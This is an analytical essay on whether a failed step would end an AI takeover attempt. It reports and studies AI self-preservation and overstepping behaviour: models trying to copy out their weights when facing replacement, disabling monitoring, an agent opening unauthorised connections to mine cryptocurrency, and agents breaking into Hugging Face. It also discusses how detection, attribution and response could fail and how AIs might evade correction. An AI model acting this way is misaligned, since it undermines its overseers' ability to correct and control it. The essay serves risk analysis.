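# Whether a failed step ends an AI takeover attempt

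## What has to happen for a failed step to end the attempt

In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems take control from humans against their will. On a common account, given in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), this might happen because AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests may prefer a world they fully control, and so may choose to disempower the people trying to control them. Writers differ on what humans would lose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises a 2024 account by Bales, which separates domination (AI systems exercise power over people), incapacitation (they undermine people's power to get what they want) and disenfranchisement (they play the key role in deciding humanity's future). The speed of a takeover is also uncertain. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace allows for both rapid destruction and a slow build-up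 of power and resources in the hands of AI systems.

A takeover attempt is a course of action by one or more AI systems aimed at taking control in this sense. People could also lose control without any attempt, by gradually handing over decisions until they could no longer take them back, but that is a different problem. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, the capability to undermine human control does not lead to an attempt unless an AI also has a propensity to use it. Whether future systems will have that propensity is much disputed. Here we assume that an AI does make an attempt, and consider whether a failed step would end it.

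### The conjunctive argument

Many sceptics think a takeover attempt would fail because too many things have to go right. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, considered the more extreme case of human extinction in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He concluded that an AI would need to have extinction as an objective, gain control of the key physical systems, persuade humans to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep going without human support. If it lacked any of the four, it would fail. Takeover requires less than extinction, since an AI could rule over living people, so not all of the list applies to takeover, but the reasoning still does. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, makes a similar case in *The bullseye framework: my case against AI doom*. He notes that one well-known takeover scenario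 involves "four or five different wildly difficult steps", and that people can delete the AI at any moment until it openly rebels.

The arithmetic is simple. Call a step one action that must succeed before the attempt can go further. Suppose the plan has ten steps, and that each has an 80% chance of success once the steps before it have succeeded. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%. This is the conjunctive argument in its simplest form. ("Conjunctive" comes from logic: *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* defines a conjunctive model as one in which a disaster needs several conditions to hold together, so that it can be no likelier than the least likely of them.)

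The 11% depends heavily on the 80% assigned to each step, since ten steps at 99% each give about 90%. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* rightly warns against inferring that an event is unlikely merely because someone has split it into ten parts, an error close to what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. But even with better estimates for each step, the calculation would give only the chance of ten successes in ten first tries. That equals the chance of takeover only if a single failure, at any step, ends the attempt. If the AI can survive one failure at each step and try again at the same odds, it gets through each step 96% of the time, and its chance of getting through all ten rises to about 66%.

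So the argument holds only if all or nearly all failures are fatal. A fatal failure is a failed step after which the attempt cannot resume. A setback is a failed step after which the AI has lost time, resources or position but can continue.

This objection applies less to some versions of the argument, because not everything they multiply is a step. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* uses four conditions for disaster from a given AI project: the AI has incentives to take over, its developers fail to give it the goals they intended, it gets access to real-world resources, and it is powerful enough to win. The first two are facts about the AI, and an AI with no motive for takeover won't keep trying to acquire one. Retries matter for actions, such as getting out of a restricted network or recruiting a human helper.

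### Four links between failure and defeat

The usual explanation for why a failed step would end the attempt is exposure, meaning that people see what the AI was doing and stop it. This explanation involves four separate events.

For a failed step to end the attempt, it has to be followed by detection, attribution and response, in that order. Detection means that someone able to act notices that something went wrong, so an alert that nobody reads doesn't count. Attribution means that they correctly trace what they noticed to an AI acting against its overseers' wishes. Response means that they decide to act and that their action ends the attempt, whether it is a software patch, a worldwide shutdown or something in between.

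The chance that a failed step is fatal, written *q*, is the product of these chances:

*q* = (chance of detection) × (chance of attribution, given detection) × (chance of a response that ends the attempt, given attribution)

The last factor is the chance that people decide to act multiplied by the chance that their action works. If each of the four links holds with a probability of 80%, *q* is about 41%, and most failed steps set the attempt back without ending it. This is a slight problem for the conjunctive argument. Someone who doubts a ten-step plan because the chances multiply is relying on a four-step plan to catch it, and those chances multiply too. The earlier caution also applies here. If each link holds with a probability of 99%, *q* is about 96%, and the argument holds up well.

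*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), gives reasons to doubt the 99%. It found gaps all along the chain. Governments and developers had no agreed set of warning signs, and models may behave differently in tests than in use. Industry safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and containment might not work if an AI had already gained control of significant resources before anyone detected it. These findings don't give a value for *q*, but they make it hard to assume that any of the links will hold.

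The product is also a simplification. An attempt can end without anyone noticing it, because its one opportunity has passed or because the developer retires the model on schedule. People who misread a failure can still end the attempt by luck, for example by wiping a machine they think a human hacker has entered. The formula omits both cases, so its result is somewhat too low. The value of *q* also varies between steps, because people would react differently to a refused login and a failed seizure of a data centre.

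### One failure, followed down each branch

In a hypothetical case, a developer runs a model inside the company network as a coding agent, a system that writes and runs software by itself. The agent tries to copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to a server outside the company. A firewall blocks the transfer, so the step fails.

A failed step may go unnoticed. If a firewall blocks the AI and nobody reads the log entry, the AI has lost a few minutes and learned that this route is closed. It may not keep even that knowledge, since an agent without notes starts its next task from nothing. But an agent could realistically keep notes. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a review of that year's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, includes agents that wrote instructions into their own future contexts, the text a model works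 from. None of the incidents was a takeover attempt. Lemieux and Abouzeid call the agents deviant rather than criminal because they broke rules and constraints without the intent that "crime" implies. The incidents can still provide evidence about the links between a failed step and the end of an attempt: what people noticed, how they interpreted it, and what they did next.

An engineer may also see the alert but blame it on a faulty backup job or a human intruder. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an agent model called ROME, describes a similar case at the Chinese company Alibaba. A firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, and the team at first treated it as a conventional security incident, such as a misconfiguration or an outside compromise. The source was the model in training, which had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside address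 and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. The report gives no sign that the model aimed to take control, and the team eventually found the cause, so the case is better evidence that engineers can be slow to trace an alert to a model than that they fail to.

Blaming the wrong attacker can waste time and also lead to the wrong response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. Participants favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They didn't learn that AI agents were responsible until the second round, about a week later in game time. The designers wrote that delay into the scenario, so the exercise can't be used to estimate how often attribution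 would fail, but it does suggest that the choice of response would depend heavily on attribution.

In the next branch, tolerance, people detect the failure and attribute it correctly, yet keep using the AI much as before. They might do so because the firewall worked, nobody was hurt, and a product depends on the agent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the general problem as dependence, in which an organisation keeps the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off but has no workable alternative to it. The event may also not look serious. On the five-level warning scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), isolated incidents in deployed systems are at Level 2, while evidence of strategic concealment is at Level 4. A blocked copy could therefore rank low or high depending on whether investigators found that the agent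 had tried to hide it.

The company might instead patch the hole by closing the route and revoking the agent's credentials, then put the agent back to work. This sets the AI back but doesn't end the attempt if the AI still has the same aims and other routes to try. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) reconstructs the run-up to OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which included both a kind of tolerance and a patch. In June 2026 monitoring picked up agents scanning a network for open entry points, but nobody stopped the evaluation. After an outage, responders removed the compromised deployment and revoked credentials. Cyber evaluations then resumed before anyone had connected the agents' shared communication with their repeated probing.

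Finally, the company may succeed in ending the attempt by shutting the model down and deleting every copy it holds, provided no copy exists elsewhere. The blocked transfer matters so much in the invented case because a developer can delete what is on its own servers. Once a copy has got out, stopping the known systems may not be enough, so Gruetzemacher (2026) lists containment and threat neutralisation as separate parts of a response. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which the players recognised a rogue AI and shut it down internationally, unplugging the servers. They still lost, because the shutdown took a few months and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The exercise reflects the assumptions of the people in the room, so it is weak evidence of how likely this outcome is, but it illustrates how an attempt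 could survive even when detection, attribution and a drastic decision all go well.

### What exactly ends

So far "the AI" has meant three different things. The first is a single run, one session in which the system works on one task. The second is the model, meaning the trained weights and every copy of them, which may be carrying out thousands of runs at once. The third is the developer's line of models, each of which replaces the last.

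If the company in the invented case kills the agent's session, it ends that run but does almost nothing to the model. Every other run uses the same weights, and whatever disposed one of them to copy itself out is probably present in the rest. If the company withdraws the model and deletes every copy, it ends that model, but it will presumably train another with similar methods, perhaps without having understood what went wrong. This sets back the company's line of models, which ends only if the company stops building such systems or someone forces it to.

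The conjunctive argument sounds different depending on whether a failed step ends a single AI system, a line of models, or AI development as a whole. In one future imagined in titotal's *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024), "GPT-8" rebels too early and gets its company shut down before the company can build the "GPT-10" that might have won, so the failure ends that line of models. In a longer story in the same essay, people dismiss the first escapes as bad malware, then regulate, then relax, and agree on a near-total ban only after several rounds of attacks and thousands of deaths. Most of those failures end the AI systems responsible but only set back AI development as a whole, even though titotal is sceptical about takeover and thinks humanity comes out on top.

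*AI doom is not only disjunctive* estimates a 5.25% risk from the first project to build artificial general intelligence, by multiplying probabilities of 35%, 25%, 75% and 80% for its four conditions. Its overall estimate is about 25%, because many projects will follow and any of them could go wrong, even assuming that the risk per project falls as people get better at alignment and monitoring. The inputs are off-the-cuff guesses, but the structure of the argument doesn't depend on them. A person can accept that any given model would probably fail and still think that the series is dangerous.

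Strictly speaking, a new model with different aims and no memory of the old one would be making a new attempt, and the old attempt would be over, though that may do little to reassure people who want to stay in control.

There are three main views about failed steps in a takeover attempt. The first is that failure ends the attempt, because it exposes the AI, and people then shut it down and guard against the next one. The second is that failure is usually a setback, because at least one of those things doesn't happen and the AI, its copies or its successors carry on. The third is that a capable AI would not risk failing, and would wait until it was almost sure to win.

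## The case that one failed step ends the attempt

Sceptics who say that a failed step would be fatal usually have an open attack in mind. An AI might prepare in secret for years, but titotal argues that at some point it has to move against people openly, and that if the attack fails, people can delete it. In this case, few steps seem to separate failure from defeat. People would notice an attempt to seize a power grid, probably work out what was behind it, and have good reason to respond with force.

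People would also start with most of the resources. AI systems run on computers that people own and can switch off. Grace adds that AI systems may have no property, votes, wages or public trust, and that people can go on withholding all of these. She knows of no reason to think that an advantage in intelligence must eventually outweigh such disadvantages, and points out that elephants don't rule over gnats. Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who takes the risk of takeover seriously, describes similar constraints in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He writes that an AI that outperforms the best individual humans may still lose to human organisations with AI tools of their own, and that large-scale manufacturing or research needs infrastructure that is hard to hide.

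The most ambitious sceptical claim is that one AI's failure would also end the danger from other AIs. Deleting the failed model does little about its successors, so the failure would have to turn governments and the public against every AI of that kind. titotal thinks it would. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for two decades, and the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power for decades despite a surprisingly low death toll. If people reacted the same way to an AI that had deliberately killed someone, the next AI would face closer monitoring and better security than the first.

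This is persuasive for open attacks, but a takeover plan would probably consist mostly of quieter steps. titotal himself divides the plan into a scheming phase, in which the AI gathers resources and knowledge, and an attacking phase. A refused login during the scheming phase exposes very little. Suppose that eight of the ten steps in the earlier example are quiet enough to allow one retry each, and the last two allow none. If each try has an 80% chance of success, the AI has about a 46% chance of completing all ten steps, compared with 11% if every failure is fatal. The risk of exposure in the final attack is therefore not enough to make the plan hopeless, and the sceptic needs some reason to think that exposure would come earlier.

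### The most overconfident AI attacks first

titotal's reason is that a careless AI may expose a careful one. He calls this the Leeroy Jenkins principle, after a video of the online game *World of Warcraft* in which one player charges at the monsters while his team is still planning, and gets the whole team killed. If many AIs are secretly planning to take over, the first attack will come from whichever of them most underestimates the difficulty. It will probably fail, and people will then be on their guard against the rest.

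He illustrated this with a simple simulation in which a thousand AIs plot at once. Each estimates how many years' worth of resources it needs before attacking (enough, say, for an 80% chance of victory), and attacks when it thinks it is ready. The correct answer is ten years. The estimates are normally distributed around that answer with a standard deviation of two years, so about two-thirds of the AIs guess between eight and twelve. Over repeated runs, the first attack came most often at about 3.8 years and never came close to ten.

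The result follows because about one value in a thousand in a normal distribution lies more than 3.1 standard deviations below the mean. Here the cutoff is 3.8 years, which is 6.2 years below the mean of ten. A thousand AIs will typically include about one with a guess that low, however sensible the other 999 are.

Reducing the number of AIs weakens the effect quite slowly. With ten AIs, the first attack most often comes at about 7.5 years. The chance that it comes on time is one in 1,024, because all ten would have to guess ten years or more. The number has to fall to three before titotal finds a decent chance that the first attacker is ready, and by the same reasoning that chance is one in eight. He thinks the first of the three is just as likely to attack at least four years too early as to be ready, but the distribution he describes makes the early attack only about half as likely.

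Companies release AI models one after another, so he also simulated a series of releases over five years. The time a model actually needs falls from ten years for the earliest to one year for the latest, and the standard deviation of the estimates falls from three years to one. Across 10,000 runs, the median first attack came 1.7 years in, and the median attacker moved 7.6 years too soon. The better models arrived too late to make up for the large errors in the early models' estimates.

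The AIs did better in one version. titotal spread the releases over 50 years and let the preparation time needed fall from 100 years to one, and the standard deviation of the AIs' errors fall from ten years to a tenth of a year. The early models spent so long preparing that faster, more accurate later models overtook them, so the first attack was well prepared. When he lowered the starting requirement from 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again. He considers the version in which the AIs succeed unlikely, and says that even there people would have more time to uncover the plots. But the outcome depends on how large the early errors are and how fast models improve, and nobody knows how accurately a real AI would judge its chances against humanity.

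### What the simulation takes for granted

The simulation treats each AI's estimate as independent, which is doubtful. A developer may run thousands of copies of one model, and copies with the same weights and similar information will tend to make the same mistakes. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text. If all thousand AIs shared 90% of the variance in their estimates, the most overconfident one would typically attack about two years before the group's average date, compared with about six years in the original simulation. If the group also erred towards caution, the first attack could easily come on time.

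This also affects titotal's answer to the objection that there may be only a few AIs. He doubts there will be so few, especially if separate versions of a model count as separate AIs. But his argument depends on the number of independent judgements, which could be close to three even in a world with millions of running copies.

The simulation also doesn't calculate whether the first attack fails. The 80% chance of victory applies to an attack at the right time, and the simulation has no figure for an attack six years early. The claim that an AI with less than half the resources it needs would lose is an assumption, though it seems a reasonable one.

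The simulation's biggest omission is the human response. It ends with the first attack and includes no people, so it doesn't show whether people would notice the attack, understand it and stop the other 999 AIs. It gives some support to the idea that the first open failure would come early, but none to a high value of *q*, the chance that this failure ends the attempt.

Writers who have considered what makes a warning effective don't assume that a failed attack would provide one. Elmore argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that a warning shot works only if people already accept that such an event would confirm that AI is dangerous, recognise it quickly, and can tell from it what to do next. A clumsy attack could fail to meet any one of these conditions. In an answer to the forum question *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, one writer says that catching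 a model clearly copying out its own weights would be enough, but that catching a more innocent-looking copy would not. The writer doesn't claim that we are likely to catch a clear case. The nearest thing to a real test is the response to the AI incidents of 2026, none of which was a takeover attempt.

### Objections and replies

titotal lists several objections himself. One is that AI might improve so fast that it goes from harmless to unbeatable before any AI has had time to blunder. He replies that such rapid growth is extremely unlikely, and that most experts seem to agree. He also points out that if growth takes off only above some level of ability, weaker AIs could still attack before anyone reaches it.

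The second reply is better because it doesn't depend on a forecast. But it requires a fairly wide range of capability in which AIs are strong enough to frighten people but too weak to win. Nate Soares, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 77%, thinks the range is narrow. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he argues that the usefulness of thinking can change sharply while its quality improves slowly. A million hours of work by six-year-olds may be useless for a task that fourteen-year-olds could manage in the same time, and AI developers might pass the equivalent point "in a weekend". If he is right, there may be no failed attack to learn from. titotal's argument depends on progress being gradual when AIs first become dangerous, which is one of the main points the two sides disagree about.

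Another objection is that AIs might be very risk-averse and attack only when almost certain of victory. titotal accepts that some might, but sees no reason why all of them would. Waiting is risky too, because people may discover the plot or a stronger AI with different goals may appear. A flawed AI that expects its developer to replace it has little to lose, and one that places enough value on winning might attack even with odds of a million to one against it.

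He needs only one such AI, so the reply works up to a point. But an AI willing to attack at those odds will usually make a weak attempt that fails, and people are more likely to dismiss a weak attack than a frightening one.

titotal recognises this problem. The AI that is worst at forecasting is probably also bad at attacking, "perhaps laughably so", and people might conclude that there is no threat. He answers that this would matter only if there were few hostile AIs. If one attack followed another, each a little stronger than the last, he thinks people would catch on.

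Others are less confident. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a disaster that could serve as a warning would almost necessarily come from an AI much dumber than one that could kill everyone. Soares predicts that people would dismiss the failure by saying the system was too stupid, and would keep building smarter ones. That explanation would be partly true, which would make it harder to argue against.

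titotal's reply is reasonable as a prediction about a long series of attacks, but in making it he gives up the claim that a single failure is enough. He concludes in his essay that support for drastic safety measures would soar if several attacks occurred, and the ban in his longer story likewise comes only after repeated attacks. This is a reason to think humanity would win in the end, provided it survives every attack along the way. He also expects one exposed attack to provoke others, because AIs that had been waiting to attack would foresee a crackdown. That would remove any doubt about the danger, but people would have to deal with many attacks at once.

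His argument is stronger when he considers whether hostile AIs might cooperate and restrain the reckless ones. A rational AI couldn't count on an irrational one to keep a bargain, members of the conspiracy would have reasons to betray it, and a conspiracy gives people more to detect. This reasoning works well for AIs with different training and goals, but less well for copies of a single model.

Finally, he considers what would happen if training removed every hostile AI before release. No AI would then attempt a takeover, but he still expects warnings, because people would misuse AI and well-meaning systems would make lethal mistakes. An AI that sent smallpox to the wrong laboratory could alarm the public as much as a rebellion would. This broadens his case, since the event that protects us from a takeover attempt doesn't have to be a failed step in one.

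### Carlsmith on correction

Carlsmith shares some of these expectations but is more cautious about what follows from them. He calls it "correction" when people notice an AI seeking power and prevent it from getting any. This might be as easy as shutting a system down after it tries to open a Bitcoin wallet, or as hard as removing an AI that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. Weaker systems are easier to correct and worse at predicting when people will correct them, so he thinks early failures are likely if there is a problem at all. He also finds it plausible that people would contain much more harmful failures later, such as AIs stealing money or seizing infrastructure.

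Each of these failures could also make the next one less likely. After a serious incident, companies might recall products, and governments might pass laws, sign agreements or ban some automated systems outright. Carlsmith notes that humans have held back from technologies before. Nuclear accidents contributed to large reductions in nuclear power use in countries such as the US, and people have avoided human cloning mainly for ethical reasons.

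He thinks that this "could well be enough to avert catastrophe", but he wouldn't rely on it. Developers may recognise a problem without solving it, and a quick fix may only hide it. If they penalise an AI for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies that developers would detect. More capable AIs will also be better at predicting which attempts would fail, so incidents may become rarer even if the AIs' aims haven't changed.

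This second point is awkward for the sceptic. Several quiet years after a failed attack and a round of repairs would look much the same to people whether the repairs had worked or the remaining AIs had learned what not to try.

Carlsmith also doubts that knowledge of the danger would stop everyone. Some developers would accept the risk for profit or power, and more careful ones would then feel pressure to keep up. He compares this with climate change, which remains unsolved even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s. He admits the comparison is imperfect, partly because harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace.

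In May 2022 he put the overall chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%, up from his original 5% or so. Both figures also reflect his doubts about whether anyone will build such systems by then and how hard it will be to make them safe, so neither is an estimate of how well correction would work.

Much depends on how society responds, which Carlsmith and Soares discuss in their exchange. Soares calls the coronavirus a "10 trillion dollar warning shot about pandemics" and bets that it won't even lead to a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. He asks why a society that can't stop a handful of academics would stop an industry with enormous amounts of money at stake. Carlsmith finds the example fairly compelling, but points to the strong reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters.

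He then imagines an AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon before people regain control by turning off the entire internet. He expects this would lead to research bans, and perhaps to countries threatening to bomb each other's computing clusters. Soares agrees that such an event might be enough, but thinks it is unlikely because the AI would have to fall within a very narrow range of ability.

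History doesn't settle the matter, because both sides can find a precedent. But the size of the failure in this example matters for the sceptic. The two men come close to agreeing about a disaster that kills 50 million people, while the conjunctive argument depends on people responding decisively when an AI fails at one step in ten.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

Sometimes a small failure is enough to end an attempt. XZ Utils is a free compression tool included in many versions of Linux. Over more than two years, someone worked their way into the project and planted hidden code in two official releases. According to Tux Machines' *A backdoor in xz* (2024), the apparent aim was to bypass the login checks of SSH, a standard tool for controlling computers remotely.

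The plan failed because logins on some test systems were using too much processing power. Andres Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, explained that he had noticed this and some odd error messages over the preceding weeks. He first thought that someone had tampered with the copy supplied by Debian, a version of Linux, and then traced the code to the XZ project itself. He wasn't looking for intruders. *XZ Backdoor Attack*, an account by the security company Xygeni, describes him as a database developer and not a security analyst.

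Freund published his findings on a security mailing list on 29 March 2024. Within 40 minutes Liguori (2024) had replied that nobody should trust anything from the project's website, including older releases. About three hours after the first message, Delalande (2024) asked for extra scrutiny of changes to the core of Linux that involved the same person. By the next day GitHub, which hosted the code, had disabled the project's pages, and Patrakov (2024) noted that the links had stopped working. Most of the affected versions of Linux were very new or continuously updated, according to Linux Compatible, so the backdoor had not yet reached most established systems.

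This is close to what the sceptic expects of a failed takeover attempt. One oddity led people to discover the plan, identify the culprit and respond effectively, and they immediately suspected everything else the culprit had touched. It also shows that a plan can fail through a side effect its author didn't think to check.

This case may not generalise, however. We know about this backdoor because someone caught it, and we don't know how many others have gone undetected. Its detection owed a lot to luck, since the campaign had run for more than two years before a slow login exposed it. Users could also go back to an earlier version of the compression tool and lose almost nothing, whereas a company that had built its business around an AI system would find it much harder to give up.

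Disabling a code repository also doesn't stop the person who planted the backdoor. Whoever it was lost two years of work and a false identity, but could start again on another project under another name, knowing what had gone wrong.

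## The case that a failed step is a setback

Writers who expect failed steps to be setbacks think that an AI could often try again, as whoever wrote the XZ backdoor could, even if everyone knew where the AI was. Its developer might misunderstand the failure, fix too little, or decide that it needed to keep using the system.

These writers' case can hold even if only one link between failure and defeat is weak. If people detect 95% of failed steps and correctly attribute 95% of those, but end the attempt in only a fifth of the cases they attribute, then *q*, the chance that a failed step ends the attempt, is about 18%. Most of these writers accept that people would notice the early failures, but doubt that people would interpret them correctly or do enough about them.

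### Explaining incidents away

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base their case on what AI companies have already done. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that companies have seen models planning to steal their own weights and have kept those models online. According to them, the companies dismissed each incident on the grounds that the AI was too incompetent to have succeeded or that it behaved that way only because the test was contrived.

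These excuses affect different links. Someone who blames the test rejects attribution, because they think the AI was reacting to an artificial situation or playing a part, rather than working against its overseers. People who call the AI incompetent accept that it tried to escape but see no need to respond.

Attribution is also hard because people who agree on what happened can disagree about what it means. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made this point about Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. He called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", and wrote that some people will see only a minor bug in what others call a warning. Elmore similarly says in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that several earlier warnings came to nothing because even the experts couldn't agree on what they were seeing.

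Experts still disagreed in July 2026, after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom quotes one expert, Buckley, who blamed the people running the test because they had rewarded the models for reaching an objective, relaxed some of the usual security controls, and underestimated what the models would find. Buckley was wary of the phrase "rogue AI" because the models hadn't developed an agenda of their own.

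The attack wasn't a takeover attempt, and Buckley may be right about the models' motives. Buckley also accepts that the models did something nobody had planned for, which is most of what attribution requires. But blaming the test suggests a smaller response, since the company will then fix the test and keep the model.

The best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that most of the incidents people shrugged off were harmless. In test results quoted by Willison (2024), OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its monitoring 5% of the time when testers led it to believe that they were watching it and would shut it down for pursuing its goal. When it found memos describing it as misaligned and about to be replaced, it tried to copy out its weights and overwrite the new model in 2% of cases. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 also tried to steal its own weights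 when it believed that a hostile actor would retrain it. These were all controlled tests, so people who kept using the models may have judged the danger correctly.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the AIs were weak and that nobody knows whether they were really scheming or acting out the role of a rogue AI. So people's indifference up to 2025 is poor evidence of how they would respond to an AI that harmed someone outside a laboratory. The July attack is better evidence, and the response to it was mixed. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes the attack as a warning that caused international concern but still hasn't had the attention it deserves.

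### The Lemoine effect

Yudkowsky and Soares think that by the time AI misbehaviour becomes harmful, people will have learned to ignore it. They call this the Lemoine effect, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. According to *The Lemoine Effect*, the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early, and other people correctly dismiss it because the technology isn't yet dangerous. Anyone who raises the same alarm later struggles to be taken seriously, even if the technology has changed.

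This resembles titotal's Leeroy Jenkins principle, but applied to people instead of AIs. The most easily alarmed observer gives the first warning, which is therefore likely to be false. If both principles hold, the public would already have heard several false alarms before the clumsy early attacks that titotal's argument relies on.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the effect with machine consciousness. In films and novels, an AI that says it has feelings has crossed an obvious line, and only the villains ignore it. Real chatbots crossed that line early because they had learned to imitate people, and companies responded by instructing them not to make confident claims about consciousness. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same with deception and escape, where small, unimpressive cases come first, people get used to them, and each later case is only slightly worse than the last.

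But the example doesn't show as much as they want. Their best guess is that current AIs aren't conscious, which would mean the alarms people have dismissed so far were false. To demonstrate the Lemoine effect, they would need a case in which people dismissed a true alarm because of earlier false ones.

People's reactions may also have depended on what the AI could do. In 2023 Bing told Seth Lazar, a professor at the Australian National University, that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. A 2026 Fortune article says most people weren't very worried because they knew it couldn't carry out these threats. It also argues that AI agents now can. If people stayed calm because the chatbot was powerless, they might not stay calm when AI systems become dangerous.

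There is some sign that years of false alarms haven't made people in the AI industry indifferent. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter that Fortune (2026) lists alongside earlier warnings about AI. But signing a letter is a much smaller step than turning off an AI system, and the signers already knew more about AI than almost anyone else.

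### Retraining until the behaviour is rare

Even if people agree that a model has acted against its developer's wishes, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the developer's repairs would remove the cause. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they compare AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers found that the fire probably started at a wire next to a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. A door had worn away the wire's insulation. Because the engineers knew this, they could change the design, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded.

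When an AI misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare. Nobody can identify the faulty part, because the model's inner workings came from training rather than an engineer's design. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. Sycophancy was still a problem in August 2025, months after well-known cases that they link to psychosis and suicide.

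A rare behaviour can still happen often if a company uses a model enough. Suppose retraining cuts escape attempts from one session in fifty to one in a million. A company that runs ten million sessions a day would still see about ten attempts a day.

Carlsmith worries that a quick fix may only hide a problem, and Ajeya Cotra thinks that replacing the model could do the same. Cotra is a researcher at METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, and co-wrote an independent investigation into the July attack. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, she says that if a company shelves a misbehaving model and tries a slightly different training method, the new method might just happen not to show the problem. Similarly, if developers discard the training sessions in which a monitor caught the model cheating and train on the rest, they may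 reward the cheating that the monitor missed.

A made-up example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose that 90 out of every 100 models trained with some method have dangerous aims, and that testing catches 80% of the dangerous ones. Out of every 100 models, 10 safe ones and 18 dangerous ones would pass, so if the developer keeps training models until one passes, the model it releases has about a 64% chance of being dangerous. If only 10 out of every 100 were dangerous to begin with, the chance would be about 2% with the same tests. A developer that has already discarded several models should therefore be less reassured when the next one passes.

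On this view, developers can respond to a failed step by addressing its causes as well as its symptoms. Cotra suggests removing the training tasks that reward cheating, keeping the monitors' findings out of the rewards, and perhaps returning to a version of the model from before the trouble began. She calls these measures a minimum and says they wouldn't solve the problem, partly because companies are moving too fast to check their work properly.

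Making a behaviour rare may also help more than Yudkowsky and Soares think. A long plan needs an AI that keeps following it, and if a model turned hostile at random in one session out of a million, few of its copies would help it. This argument fails if the model misbehaves only when it sees a good opportunity, rather than at random.

Companies also sometimes withdraw a model altogether. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, understood that OpenAI had encrypted the model he and Cotra were discussing, so that even its own researchers couldn't use it. That is a stronger response than Yudkowsky and Soares had seen from the industry in 2025. Cotra thinks withdrawing the model was a natural reaction but had a downside, because researchers could have studied it under tighter security to find out why it misbehaved. If she is right, withdrawing a model this way can make the next one harder to fix.

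### When stopping costs too much

A developer might also understand the danger and still keep using the AI. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked whether catching an AI trying to escape would persuade developers to stop using it, and he wasn't sure it would.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has written a story in which people keep responding to failures and lose anyway. AI systems run more and more of the economy, and some of them cheat. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory's AI colludes with the auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, automated drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications so everything there looks fine.

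People fix each of these problems by penalising AI systems for fraud discovered later, auditing the auditors, and checking on the city by satellite. This works for a long time, and life improves in most measurable ways. But the systems learn to make sure that nothing ever looks wrong, and the checks on them grow too complicated for anyone to understand. People could still turn everything off, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Eventually the AI systems take over the sensors and data centres, and the people who would have intervened are dead or powerless.

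In the early failures in this story, the AIs are cheating on separate tasks and share no plan, so these failures aren't steps in a takeover attempt. They are relevant because people respond to each one sensibly and make the systems safer to use, which gives people more reason to depend on them.

Christiano didn't offer the story as his main prediction. He thought it portrayed alignment as harder, society as more competent and the outcome as worse than he expected, and he put it at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each. He also thought the situation would be much less frightening if change came more slowly, because people would have longer to solve the underlying problem.

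*AI 2027*, another piece of fiction, follows an American company called OpenBrain whose best model, Agent-4, turns out to be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended. Once there is evidence against Agent-4, a committee has to choose between continuing to use it and slowing down. If the committee continues, AI systems eventually kill almost everyone with biological weapons. If it slows down, the company investigates and shuts Agent-4 down.

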